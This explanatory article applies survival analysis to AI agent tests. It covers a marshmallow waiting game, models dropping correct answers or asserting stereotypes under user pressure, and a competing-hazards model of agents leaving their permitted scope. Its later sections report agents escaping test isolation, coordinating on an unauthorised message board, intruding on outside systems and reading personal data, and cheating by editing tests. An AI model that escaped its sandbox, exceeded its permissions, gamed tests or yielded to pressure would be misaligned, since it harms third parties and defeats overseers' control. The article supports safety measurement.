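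At the first step, 6.2% of agents ate. If the hazard had stayed at that level, the run risk over 20 steps would have been 1 − 0.938^20, or 72%. The actual figure was 17.6%. The hazard over the other 19 steps must therefore have averaged about 0.7%, a ninth of its starting value. Anyone who had tested only the first step and applied the constant-hazard formula would have overstated the run risk fourfold. (The 17.6% appears to be an average that gives every combination of model and condition equal weight. Of all the runs, 14,025 ended in eating, which is 16.6%.)

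The word "commitment" only loosely describes what the agent does in this game. The agent is told that it may eat at any time, so eating breaks no instruction, and an agent playing a child who craves sweets may eat because the role calls for it. When the prompts included neither ages nor attitudes, almost every agent waited to the end. The 17.6% therefore mostly measures how the models respond to these roles.

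### The hazard regression, term by term

To separate the effects of the conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a *discrete-time hazard regression*, which is a logistic regression on a table with one row per run per step:

log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + …

- h_i(t) is the hazard of eating for run i at step t. Dividing it by 1 − h_i(t) gives the odds, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds.
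- α_t is the baseline, a separate number for each step. Twenty steps need twenty such numbers, and nothing forces them to follow a smooth curve.
- Each x is 1 if a condition applies to the run and 0 if it doesn't. One x marks child personas, another marks compulsory self-questioning, and so on. Others mark which model is playing.
- Each β is the amount that its condition adds to the log-odds at every step.

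Raising e to the power of β gives an *odds ratio*. The β for a child persona, compared with an adult one, is 2.157, so at every step the odds of eating are e^2.157 = 8.65 times as high for the child persona if all other conditions are the same.

The ratio of 8.65 multiplies the odds of eating, not the probability. If an adult persona has a hazard of 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 8.65 gives the child a hazard of 8.0%. If the adult's hazard is 20%, the child's is 68%, only 3.4 times as high, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The ratio also applies to one step, not to a whole run. With a constant hazard of 0.3%, an adult persona would eat in 5.8% of 20-step runs, and the matching child persona would eat in 40%, about seven times as often.

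The β terms add, so the odds ratios multiply. Agents with no stated attitude to sweets had 0.24 times the odds of agents that craved sweets. A child that craves sweets therefore has 8.65/0.24, or about 36, times the odds of an adult with no stated attitude. This holds only if craving multiplies the odds by the same factor for children and adults.

The regression also assumes that each odds ratio stays the same from the first step to the last. Researchers can check this by fitting a separate ratio for each period and testing whether they differ, as *Disability and all-cause mortality in the older population* did for deaths over ten periods. The published results for the marshmallow game give a single ratio for the whole run.

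### Flat, early and late

Bogdanov and colleagues also plotted the hazard for each model and found three patterns. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, with an occasional late spike under particular personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ate mostly in the first two or three steps and rarely afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also had an early spike, but their hazard rose again between steps 14 and 19.

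The model groups are based on how the plots look, and they aren't always consistent. Qwen3-235B is in the flat group in one place and the early-spike group in another. The patterns still matter for interpreting the pooled regression, because it uses one set of baseline numbers for all eight models. Each model's term can move that baseline up or down, but it can't add a late rise for Llama alone.

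Selection among survivors could produce an early spike followed by a low hazard if the agents that play craving children eat first, leaving those less likely to eat. Removing the personas suppressed the spike and flattened the later hazard, which supports this explanation. But fixed differences between runs cannot explain a late rise. If the rise in Llama and Devstral isn't noise, the hazard increased within at least some of their conditions, and a test that stopped at step 13 would have missed the increase.

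The agents' written reasons also changed with time. An AI classifier, which agreed well with human checkers, sorted the last thought before each agent ate. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of the reasons in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six. By then 19.7% of agents mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how people write about waiting, or that there is little else in the game to mention after 15 minutes. They don't think the models tire. The written reasons are therefore weak evidence about what causes the late rise.

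### Other agents and compulsory questions

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) looks more closely at 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are probably the Gemini runs from the larger study, since both data sets cover the same 64 conditions and each contains 15 invalid runs. Extrapolating from the first step is even more misleading here. At that step 12.5% of agents ate, so a constant hazard would mean 93% ate by the end of the run, but only 24.1% did.

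| Odds ratio for eating at a given step | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior persona, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Must question itself, compared with may | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone, compared with seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Being alone lowered the odds of eating by 22% for Gemini, but the share of agents that waited to the end differed by less than one percentage point (76.3% of isolated agents and 75.4% of those in company). The personas affect behavior so strongly that most agents were probably almost certain to eat or almost certain to wait, so company could change the decisions of only a few. The effect of being alone disappeared across the eight models.

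Seeing other agents give in could cause a cascade, but the regression can't detect one because its variable records only whether an agent was in company, which doesn't change during a run. Detecting a cascade would require a covariate that changes from step to step, such as the number of others who have eaten so far. Manakina and colleagues plotted these numbers but left them out of the model, and they acknowledge that this limits any causal claim.

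The plots also need careful reading. In the larger study, the average share of peers that had already eaten sometimes fell as the game went on, even though an agent can't undo eating its marshmallow. Agents surrounded by eaters tended to eat and leave, so those still playing had seen fewer of their peers eat.

Manakina and colleagues expected compulsory self-questioning to steady the agents, but 25.8% of agents that had to question themselves ate, compared with 22.3% of those that could choose whether to. Nearly two thirds of that gap was there after the first step (13.6% against 11.4%). The researchers suggest that the questions draw attention to the temptation. Running out of questions is a less likely cause, because agents reached the limit in only about 6% of minutes and no prompt included the limit.

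### Challenging a correct answer

The second study uses conversations from the benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 700 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers a question, and the conversation counts only if that answer is right. A user then challenges the answer with up to eight messages from a fixed list, which includes "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think, and a false claim of expertise. The user can repeat one message or send all eight in random order.

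*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) fits survival models to 36,951 turns of conversations in which nine models had their answers challenged. A step is one round of challenge and reply, the event is the first wrong answer, and observation ends after round 8.

A model should keep correct answers under pressure, but it should also be able to change its mind. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also challenged models whose first answer was wrong. Suppose a challenged model drops right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c. If a share a of its first answers are right, challenges lower its accuracy by a × k and raise it by (1 − a) × c, so they help overall when a is below c/(c + k). With c at 30% and k at 10%, they help any model that starts below 75%. In three tests of Qwen models, challenges improved accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points when the model had room for a long reply,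 but not when replies were short. A benchmark that includes only correct first answers can't detect such gains, so a stubborn model and a well-informed one may have the same survival curve.

### Covariates that change during a conversation

Li and colleagues tested whether a change in the user's messages makes failure more likely. They used software that converts each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings. They call the distance between two lists *drift*, which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Abrupt drift is the distance between the current message and the one before. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far. Both can change at every round, so the hazard at round 5 can depend on what the user has just written.

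They related drift to failure with a *Cox model*:

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β · X_i(t))

Here h_0(t) is a baseline hazard shared by all conversations, and X_i(t) holds the covariates of conversation i at round t. This model resembles the marshmallow regression, except that the covariates multiply the hazard instead of the odds. Raising e to the power of β gives a *hazard ratio*.

A Cox model can estimate β without estimating the baseline hazard. Suppose three conversations are still going, and the covariates of one imply three times the hazard of each of the others. When one of the three fails, the chance that it is the riskier one is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. The baseline cancels because it multiplies all three hazards. The method computes such a probability for each failure and chooses the β that makes the observed order of failures most likely.

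Suresh and colleagues note that the method needs an approximation when several subjects fail at the same time. With only eight rounds and thousands of conversations, such ties are very common, so the logistic regression from the marshmallow game would have been a more natural choice.

Abrupt drift had hazard ratios of 1.2 for Gemini, 2.3 for gpt-oss, 2.8 for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 4.6 for GPT-4o. The ratios for cumulative drift ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Li and colleagues call abrupt drift catastrophic and cumulative drift protective, and suggest that a model may adapt after withstanding several changes.

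Both findings have simpler explanations. Since every challenge comes from the same short list, "drift" is mostly a switch from one kind of challenge to another rather than a change of topic. Some kinds may also be more persuasive than others, most obviously a message that proposes a specific wrong answer, and the regression has no covariate for the kind of message. To separate the effect of the switch from the effect of the message itself, researchers could compare the same message at the same round after different preceding messages.

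A conversation with high cumulative drift at round 6 has already survived several changes of approach, so selection alone could make drift look protective. Li and colleagues fit one Cox model with a frailty term for fixed differences between conversations, but their hazard ratios for drift come from another model without that term. Their results also conflict, because in a separate analysis the conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift are the high-risk group. Half of that group fails within about 4.2 rounds, while the low-risk group lasts at least 7.8.

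### When the hazard ratio is not constant

A Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*, which means that a given difference in covariates multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every round. The covariates may change during the conversation, but their coefficients, β, are fixed. Li and colleagues tested this assumption using Schoenfeld residuals. Each residual is the difference between a covariate's value in a conversation that failed and its expected value among the conversations still at risk in that round. They checked whether the residuals showed a trend over time. For example, if the conversations that fail have unusually high drift in early rounds but not in later ones, the effect of drift must be weakening.

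Abrupt drift failed the test in both versions of the survival model (p = 0.032 and 0.021), and the terms that let the effect of drift differ between language models failed more clearly (p = 0.003). Cumulative drift passed in both versions (p = 0.156 and 0.089). The hazard ratio of 4.6 for GPT-4o is therefore an average over eight rounds, and the effect in any one round may be larger or smaller. Li and colleagues accept this and treat the ratios as descriptive.

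For their main conclusions, they prefer *accelerated-failure-time models*, which describe the time to failure directly:

log T = μ + σε

T is the round of the first failure, μ depends on the covariates, ε is random variation and σ sets its size. A covariate that adds 0.69 to μ doubles the time to failure (e^0.69 ≈ 2), so a conversation that would have failed at round 3 fails at round 6. The distribution of ε determines the shape of the hazard. It can give a Weibull curve, with shape k = 1/σ, or a log-normal curve, whose hazard, unlike a Weibull hazard, can rise and then fall.

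Li and colleagues argue that the failed tests show a risk that accelerates during a conversation, and that these models do better because they capture it. But the tests concern the *ratio* between hazards. The baseline in a Cox model can rise or fall in any way, so an accelerating risk would not by itself make the tests fail. Selection can make them fail, because the riskiest conversations drop out of the high-drift group soonest, which makes the two groups more alike. The Weibull version, which Li and colleagues chose for their main results, also assumes a constant ratio, since doubling the time scale multiplies the hazard by 2^(−k) at every round.

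The better predictions are doubtful too. Li and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The Cox models score 0.34 overall and 0.45 at round 8, both worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. The log-normal model scores 0.000 at round 8, a near-perfect forecast of which conversations would still be intact. No model is likely to predict conversations that well. The score may be mishandling the censored runs, or the covariates may contain information about the outcome. An accelerated-failure-time model of this form uses one set of covariates per conversation, and if that set includes the drift accumulated up to the end, it contains information about how long the conversation lasted.

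### Newer models and longer arguments

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 25 turns and to more recent models. Another language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user and writes each objection in response to the last reply. In one set of 100 conversations, the user's opening question assumes a stereotype about a group of people. The event, called collapse, is the first reply that asserts the stereotype as a general truth. Of the events in these studies, this event is the closest to an unsafe action.

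The published rates at turn 5 and turn 25 make it possible to check the constant-hazard formula.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Forecast for turn 25 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 93% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 83% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The formula greatly overestimates the risk for three of the models and misses the risk for the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 9 of 100 conversations during the first five turns, but in only 1 of the 80 conversations still going during the last five. GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses in the first five turns, ten in the next five, and between two and six in each later block of five. A five-turn test would have ranked the four models correctly but estimated their risk over 25 turns poorly.

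Tang and colleagues emphasise that collapse rates rose with conversation length for every model. These rates are cumulative and can't fall, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the hazard per turn increased. For most of the models, the hazard per turn fell. Since each question appears only once per model, that fall could be due to differences in difficulty between questions.

These hazards also depend on how the user argues. In a separate set of conversations about false factual assumptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of cases against the adaptive user and 20% against a fixed script. A hazard estimated from the earlier benchmark's eight stock messages may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model responds to a persistent human. The hazards also depend on what counts as a collapse. A model that advises treating people from a certain country as thieves hasn't collapsed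 if it never asserts that they are thieves. Tang and colleagues record such advice separately, although they point out that it may do more harm than the assertion.

### Past the last observed step

All these runs are short, with limits of 20 steps, 8 rounds and 25 turns. The marshmallow regression has a separate baseline value for each of its 20 steps, so it can follow an early spike or a late rise without assuming a shape in advance, but it can't forecast beyond step 20. A Cox baseline can't forecast beyond its data either.

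Estimating how many agents would eat the marshmallow in longer runs requires assuming a curve, and at least three curves match the results at the first step (6.2%) and the last (17.6%). If the hazard stays at its average after the first step, 0.7% per step, 99.9% of agents will have eaten by step 1,000. A Weibull curve through the same two points (k = 0.37) gives 56%. If the susceptible agents have all eaten by step 20 and the others never will, the figure remains 17.6%. The 84,540 runs can't show which curve is right because they all end at step 20.

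A longer game would also change the choice the agent faces. At each step the prompt tells the agent how many of its 20 minutes have passed, so it always knows how much longer it must wait for the second marshmallow. An agent that learns at the start that it must wait 1,000 minutes might eat the first one at once.

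## Leaving the permitted scope, stopping or finishing: competing endings in the 2026 incidents

A run in the marshmallow game could end early in only one way, but most agents' runs can end in several. The agent might finish the task, give up and ask a person for help, or do something it has no permission to do. Each ending rules out the others, so an agent that nearly always finishes by step 15 has little chance to do anything unsafe at step 900.

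Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models leaving the permitted scope, stopping and finishing as competing ways for a run to end. The event of interest is a *scope escape*, the first action that has an effect outside what the operator has permitted. Bouke also checks whether the published evidence, 102 safety evaluations and 22 incidents, contains the data that the model needs. Several of the incidents are from 2026 and involve agents under test that acted against real organisations.

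### Endings, budgets and blocked attempts

Bouke calls a step an *attempt*. Each study has to say what counts as one, such as a tool call or a turn. The operator allows at most K attempts, which is the run's *budget*. At each attempt, a run that is still going can end in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task within its permissions, with probability s.
- The agent stops safely, with probability g. It declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, and takes no further action.
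- The agent escapes its scope, with probability e.

These probabilities are hazards because they apply only to runs that have not yet ended. A monitor that can halt the run adds a fourth hazard, d. The hazard of any ending, h, is the sum of these hazards. A run that uses up its budget without ending is censored.

A blocked attempt doesn't end the run. If the office agent tries to email customer records to an outsider and the mail server refuses, the agent carries on and may try again. Bouke therefore splits the escape hazard into two factors:

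e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. If the office agent tries to send records outside the company in 2% of its attempts, and the server lets 5% of those messages through, then e = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Better training might halve a, or a stricter mail server might halve b, and either change would halve e.

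Bouke cites two experiments that recorded both attempts and effects. In one, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, they tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). Agents in the second experiment tried at least as often as those in the first, but could seem better behaved if only successes were recorded. A third experiment found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, whether the model's reasoning effort was low or high. But its software blocked the prohibited tools, so the result would have been the same however often the model tried to use them.

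The split does not cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because an agent may try more often after a refusal or choose the kind of attempt most likely to work. Bouke therefore treats a and b as describing one agent in one environment, and neither number necessarily applies to another agent or environment.

### Adding up the chance of escape

Suppose 1,000 runs of an agent face a 10% escape hazard and a 10% completion hazard at every attempt, with no other endings.

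| Attempt | Runs still going | Escapes | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 64 |

After three attempts, 244 runs (24.4%) have escaped. This percentage is the *cumulative incidence* of escape, the probability that a run has ended in escape by a given attempt.

With constant hazards, there is a short formula for it. A run reaches attempt t only if none of the earlier attempts ended it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The chance that it escapes at exactly attempt t is therefore e × (1 − h)^(t−1). Adding these chances from attempt 1 to attempt K gives a geometric series, whose sum is

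F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

For the agent in the table, e is 0.1 and h is 0.2, so F(10) is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 44.6%. If e is 0.01 and h is 0.02 instead, F(10) is only 9.1%. (Bouke's paper gives 9.2%, a small error.) With an unlimited budget, both agents would escape in half of their runs, because F(K) approaches e/h as K grows. After ten attempts, though, 82% of the slower agent's runs are still going, compared with 11% of the faster agent's. Readers therefore can't tell a cautious agent from a slow one by its escape rate at a single budget unless the tester also reports how many runs had ended.

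If the hazards change during the run, the short formula no longer applies. The probability of escape is still a sum over attempts, where each term is the escape hazard at that attempt multiplied by the share of runs that reach it.

### Why a finished run is not a censored one

Completed runs end before any escape, but treating them as censored overstates the risk of escape. For the agent in the table, the Kaplan-Meier curve would fall by 10% at each attempt, putting the risk at 27.1% after three attempts and 65.1% after ten. The correct figures are 24.4% and 44.6%. With enough attempts, the estimated risk would approach 100%, although half of all runs end in completion.

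Censoring a run assumes that the event could still happen later, but a completed run has no later attempts. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for studies of joint replacement, describes the same problem with patients who die. They can no longer have an artificial hip replaced, so censoring them overstates the risk of a repeat operation.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, report that treating deaths as censored in data on stem-cell transplants put the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5%, while the correct figure was 31.6%.

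The hazards are the same under either treatment. At attempt 2, for example, the escape hazard is 80 out of 800, because both treatments drop completed runs from the count. The error comes from converting those hazards into a run risk as though escape were the only way for a run to end. That conversion gives 65.1%, which is the risk for a hypothetical agent that can never finish.

Over a long budget, other endings can greatly reduce the risk of escape. With an escape hazard of 0.001 per attempt, the risk over 1,000 attempts is 63.2% if nothing else can end the run. It falls to 2.0% if the total hazard of all endings, including escape, is 0.05 per attempt, because the average run then lasts only about 20 attempts.

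When every run has the same budget and nothing else cuts runs short, the cumulative incidence is the number of runs that have escaped divided by the number that started. If budgets differ or some runs crash, the standard method is the Aalen-Johansen estimator. For each attempt, it multiplies the estimated share of runs still going by the fraction of those runs that escape at that attempt, and adds up the results. Runs that crash or exhaust their budgets count as censored, while completions and safe stops count as endings.

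Counting a monitor's halt as a separate ending avoids the bias that comes from treating suspicious runs as censored. But the resulting risk describes the agent and its monitor together, so it can't be used to estimate what the agent would do without the monitor.

### The largest safe budget

An operator who can tolerate a certain risk of escape, ε, can set F(K) equal to ε and solve for K:

largest budget = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

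With e = 0.001, h = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives 13.5, so the operator can allow 13 attempts. The risk is 0.97% at 13 attempts and 1.02% at 14. An operator who ignored the other endings would stop the agent after 10 attempts. If the tolerance were 2% or more, the operator could allow any number of attempts, because the risk never exceeds e/h, which is 2%.

The other endings matter even more when the task is impossible. In each row of this table the escape hazard is 0.001 per attempt.

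| Task | Completion hazard | Safe-stop hazard | Escaped by attempt 20 | Escaped by attempt 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 0.049 | 0 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Impossible, agent sometimes stops | 0 | 0.01 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Impossible, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 63.2% |

The risks in these cases barely differ in a test of 20 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts they differ by a factor of more than 30. Stopping at one attempt in 100 reduces the long-run risk on an impossible task from 63% to 9%.

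The budget limit applies to a single run. If 100 independent runs each have 13 attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is 62%. If the runs depend on one another, it could be anywhere from 1% to 97%. Agents that share findings may also have different hazards from agents that work alone, in which case none of these figures applies.

The limit also assumes that the hazards are constant and do not depend on the budget. An agent that knows it has three attempts left may take risks it would not take with 300 left. Bouke therefore wants evaluations to state whether the agent knows its budget, and proposes an experiment that varies both the budget and what the agent is told about it.

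### Never-solved tasks in the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately but had set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

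OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Bouke uses these figures to compare solved and never-solved tasks. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%). The ratio between these rates is about 47, regardless of how many tasks the agents discussed.

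The 93% is rounded, which alone allows a ratio between about 44 and 51. The calculation also assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. The event is discussing a task on the board, which was unauthorised but much less serious than the intrusion.

An agent that can't solve its task keeps going for longer, so it has more attempts in which to look for outside help. The ratio of 47 therefore does not mean that agents were 47 times as likely to break the rules at each attempt. In the table above, the solvable task and the impossible task without stopping have the same escape hazard per attempt, but their risks over 1,000 attempts differ by a factor of 32. Without the number of attempts on each kind of task, we can't tell how much of the ratio comes from longer exposure and how much from a higher hazard.

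OpenAI's other findings suggest that exposure played a large part. The agents rarely gave up, so g was probably close to zero. Agents that were allowed very large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the incident. Bouke estimates from one of OpenAI's charts that almost no agents used the board at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings, while about 7% did at the highest. However, the settings are only ranked from low to high, and higher effort may change an agent's choices as well as lengthen its run.

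A task that was "never solved" may also not be impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the test's designers suspected a few tasks had no solution, and that the agents concluded the same. But impossible tasks can't fully explain why the agents carried on. According to OpenAI, most already had the correct answers by cheating, and kept going because they believed the grader would reject answers obtained that way. They were wrong about the grader, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

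### Other incidents with no way to finish

Bouke classes six of the 22 incidents as involving tasks the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. Nine reports don't make clear whether the task was possible. These counts can't show that impossible tasks raise the risk, because the list includes only runs in which something went wrong, and nobody knows what share of ordinary runs involve impossible tasks.

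One of the six comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. They occurred in 10 runs, so a survival analysis would count 10 first events. Nine were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left.

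In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI concludes that near-impossible tasks probably encourage such behaviour but don't fully explain it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. For three of them, the company identified the point just before the harmful actions began. It was action 67 in the Claude Mythos 5 run, action 764 in the run of an unreleased research model, and action 1,816 in a Claude Opus 4.7 run. A test that stopped after 50 actions would have missed all three. Opus 4.7 had by then spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success.

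These numbers show that a first unsafe action can come very late, but estimating a hazard from them requires knowing how many other runs got that far without incident. Anthropic's first review reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. The company later found a seventh run that its search had missed. It has not published how many runs were still going at each action.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the problem that could only be solved by leaving the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI system adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm, they also wrote that they thought the situation was fake, which was correct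 in these tests.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It tried to end the run, but a configuration error in the testing software blocked the stop command. It tried to give up seven more times. While the run continued, until its whole allowance of text was used, the model entered an outside party's system and read personal information.

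In the model, this agent had a safe-stop hazard of zero, the same as an agent that never tries to stop. Bouke therefore records attempts to stop separately from stops that take effect, just as the model separates out-of-scope attempts from escapes. An agent that never tries to stop needs better training, but this one did try and needed a working stop command.

The best experimental evidence on stopping concerns cheating on programming tests, which harmed nobody. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. A model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected output.

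In the main version of Zhong and colleagues' experiment, models had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, so they had no safe way to stop. On 349 tasks based on real software repairs, with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. When the models could instead flag a task for human help, which ended the run at once, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Offering it also slightly reduced the models' success on ordinary, solvable tasks.

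The drop is what we would expect if safe stops compete with cheating. If the option to ask for help left GPT-5's tendency to cheat unchanged, and every run ended in either cheating or a request for help, GPT-5 must have asked for help about ten times as often as it cheated (91% against 9%). But reading about flawed tasks may also have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* did not record requests for help as a separate outcome, so its published rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

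Instructions alone can have a large effect. On harder programming puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the software repairs, though, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser wording and 54% with strict wording.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, which corresponds to a very low b. Making them read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it left other methods open, and GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways. The same barrier therefore gives each model a different b, which is why Bouke doesn't treat b as a property of the environment alone.

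More chances to submit an answer made cheating only slightly more common. Averaged over all models, the cheating rate was 33% with one submission and 38% with several, up to ten. If each submission carried a constant 33% hazard, the rate after ten would be 98%. Probably some combinations of model and task lead to cheating straight away and others never do. Such differences in underlying risk, known as frailty in survival analysis, can make a hazard appear to fall.

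### What the evaluations leave out

Bouke's 102 evaluations all involve agents that act over several steps. Of these, 87 record some kind of out-of-scope effect or broken specification, but only 26 treat a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 20 do both. Most studies therefore measure escapes or safe stops, but not how the two compete.

In 79 evaluations, running out of budget counts as failure. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail in a test with a limit of 50 attempts. If all 30 gave up at attempt 5, at most 70 runs were still going at attempt 20. If all 30 reached the limit, they were still going at attempt 20 and could still have escaped. The hazard at attempt 20 depends on how many runs were still going, which the published total of failures doesn't show.

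The evaluations also use 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time. More than half of the evaluations either count only whole runs or don't state a budget in the unit they use. In 90 cases, it is unclear whether the budget is visible to the agent. Only 23 evaluations distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those do so only partly.

Twenty-six evaluations release at least some step-by-step records, but none includes everything needed to estimate all the hazards. The experiment with 840 runs comes closest, recording blocked attempts and exhausted budgets but not safe stops. Thirteen of the incident reports describe the agent continuing rather than stopping, while five contain no information about stopping. In 20 of the 22 incidents, an action took effect outside the permitted scope, so the incidents provide little information about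 attempts that the environment blocked.

### One row per attempt

Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for each attempt. The office agent shows how it would work.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Out of scope? | Took effect? | Tried to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a customer's email | No | – | No |
| 2 | Tries to send records to an outsider, but the server refuses | Yes | No | No |
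| 3 | Asks to hand over the task, but the software ignores the request | No | – | Yes, without effect |
| 4 | Sends the records to an outsider | Yes | Yes | No |

A benchmark that gives each run a single label would mark this one "unsafe". The four rows also show that the agent made two out-of-scope attempts, that one took effect, and that it asked for help in between. From this run alone, the estimates would be a = 2/4, b = 1/2 and e = 1/4. In practice, analysts would combine many runs and calculate the hazards separately for each attempt number.

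The full record also identifies the run, the model, the scenario and any group of agents working together. It includes whether the task was possible within the permitted scope, how many attempts the agent had, and whether the agent knew this. Other fields show whether a monitor was watching or halted the run, how the run ended or whether it was censored, what happened after any escape, and where to find the original log.

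Bouke asks that incident reports include whether the task was possible, whether the agent could stop and whether it tried to, what kind of weakness in the environment let the action succeed, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed. In one case involving an Australian government website, OpenAI detected a June event in August and disclosed it in late September.

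### How reliable the audit is

A second, blind reading of the same incident reports tested how consistently people could answer Bouke's questions. The two readings agreed on whether several agents had coordinated in 86% of cases, on whether the agent stopped safely in 77%, and on whether the task was possible in only 55%. In most disagreements about possibility, one reading had an inferred answer and the other had "unknown". The count of six impossible tasks is therefore uncertain.

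In a sample of 30 evaluations, the readings agreed on what counted as one attempt only half the time. A third reading, based on the original sources, covered 50 evaluations and 550 decisions. Of those decisions, 231 matched both earlier readings and 57 matched neither. The other 52 evaluations were read only once, which makes the totals less reliable.

Bouke also recalculated the totals with every partial or unclear answer resolved one way or the other. The number of evaluations that treat safe stopping as a full outcome could rise from 26 to 38, and the number that merge exhausted budgets with failure could rise from 79 to 90. No evaluation had all the necessary fields, however those answers were resolved.

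Bouke is the paper's only author and designed both the model and the questions, so the audit favours the information that this model needs. An evaluation that lacks several fields can still answer the question its designers asked. The collection also covers only what one search found up to 26 September 2026, and the information about the incidents is limited to what companies and government bodies chose to disclose.

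More importantly, nobody has yet used the model to estimate the hazards of a deployed agent. Bouke ran the estimator on a small local model only to check that the software worked, and drew no conclusions about how agents behave. The values of 0.001 and 0.05 in the budget calculation are therefore illustrative. To set a real budget, an operator would need to measure an escape hazard that may be too low to show up in an ordinary test.

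## What can be said when almost no test shows an unsafe event

A test with no unsafe events still puts an upper bound on the risk. Suppose the office agent completes 300 independent runs of 20 steps without leaking a file. If the true run risk were r, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. Any higher risk would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 1% per run. The *rule of three* gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces between agents and networks, uses the rule to plan its sample size, since claiming a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred clean runs. One leak in the 300 runs would raise the bound to 1.6%.

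The 300 runs contain 6,000 steps without an unsafe event, so the same rule gives an upper bound of 0.05% per step. A constant hazard of 0.05% would still give a 1,000-step run a 39% chance of at least one unsafe event.

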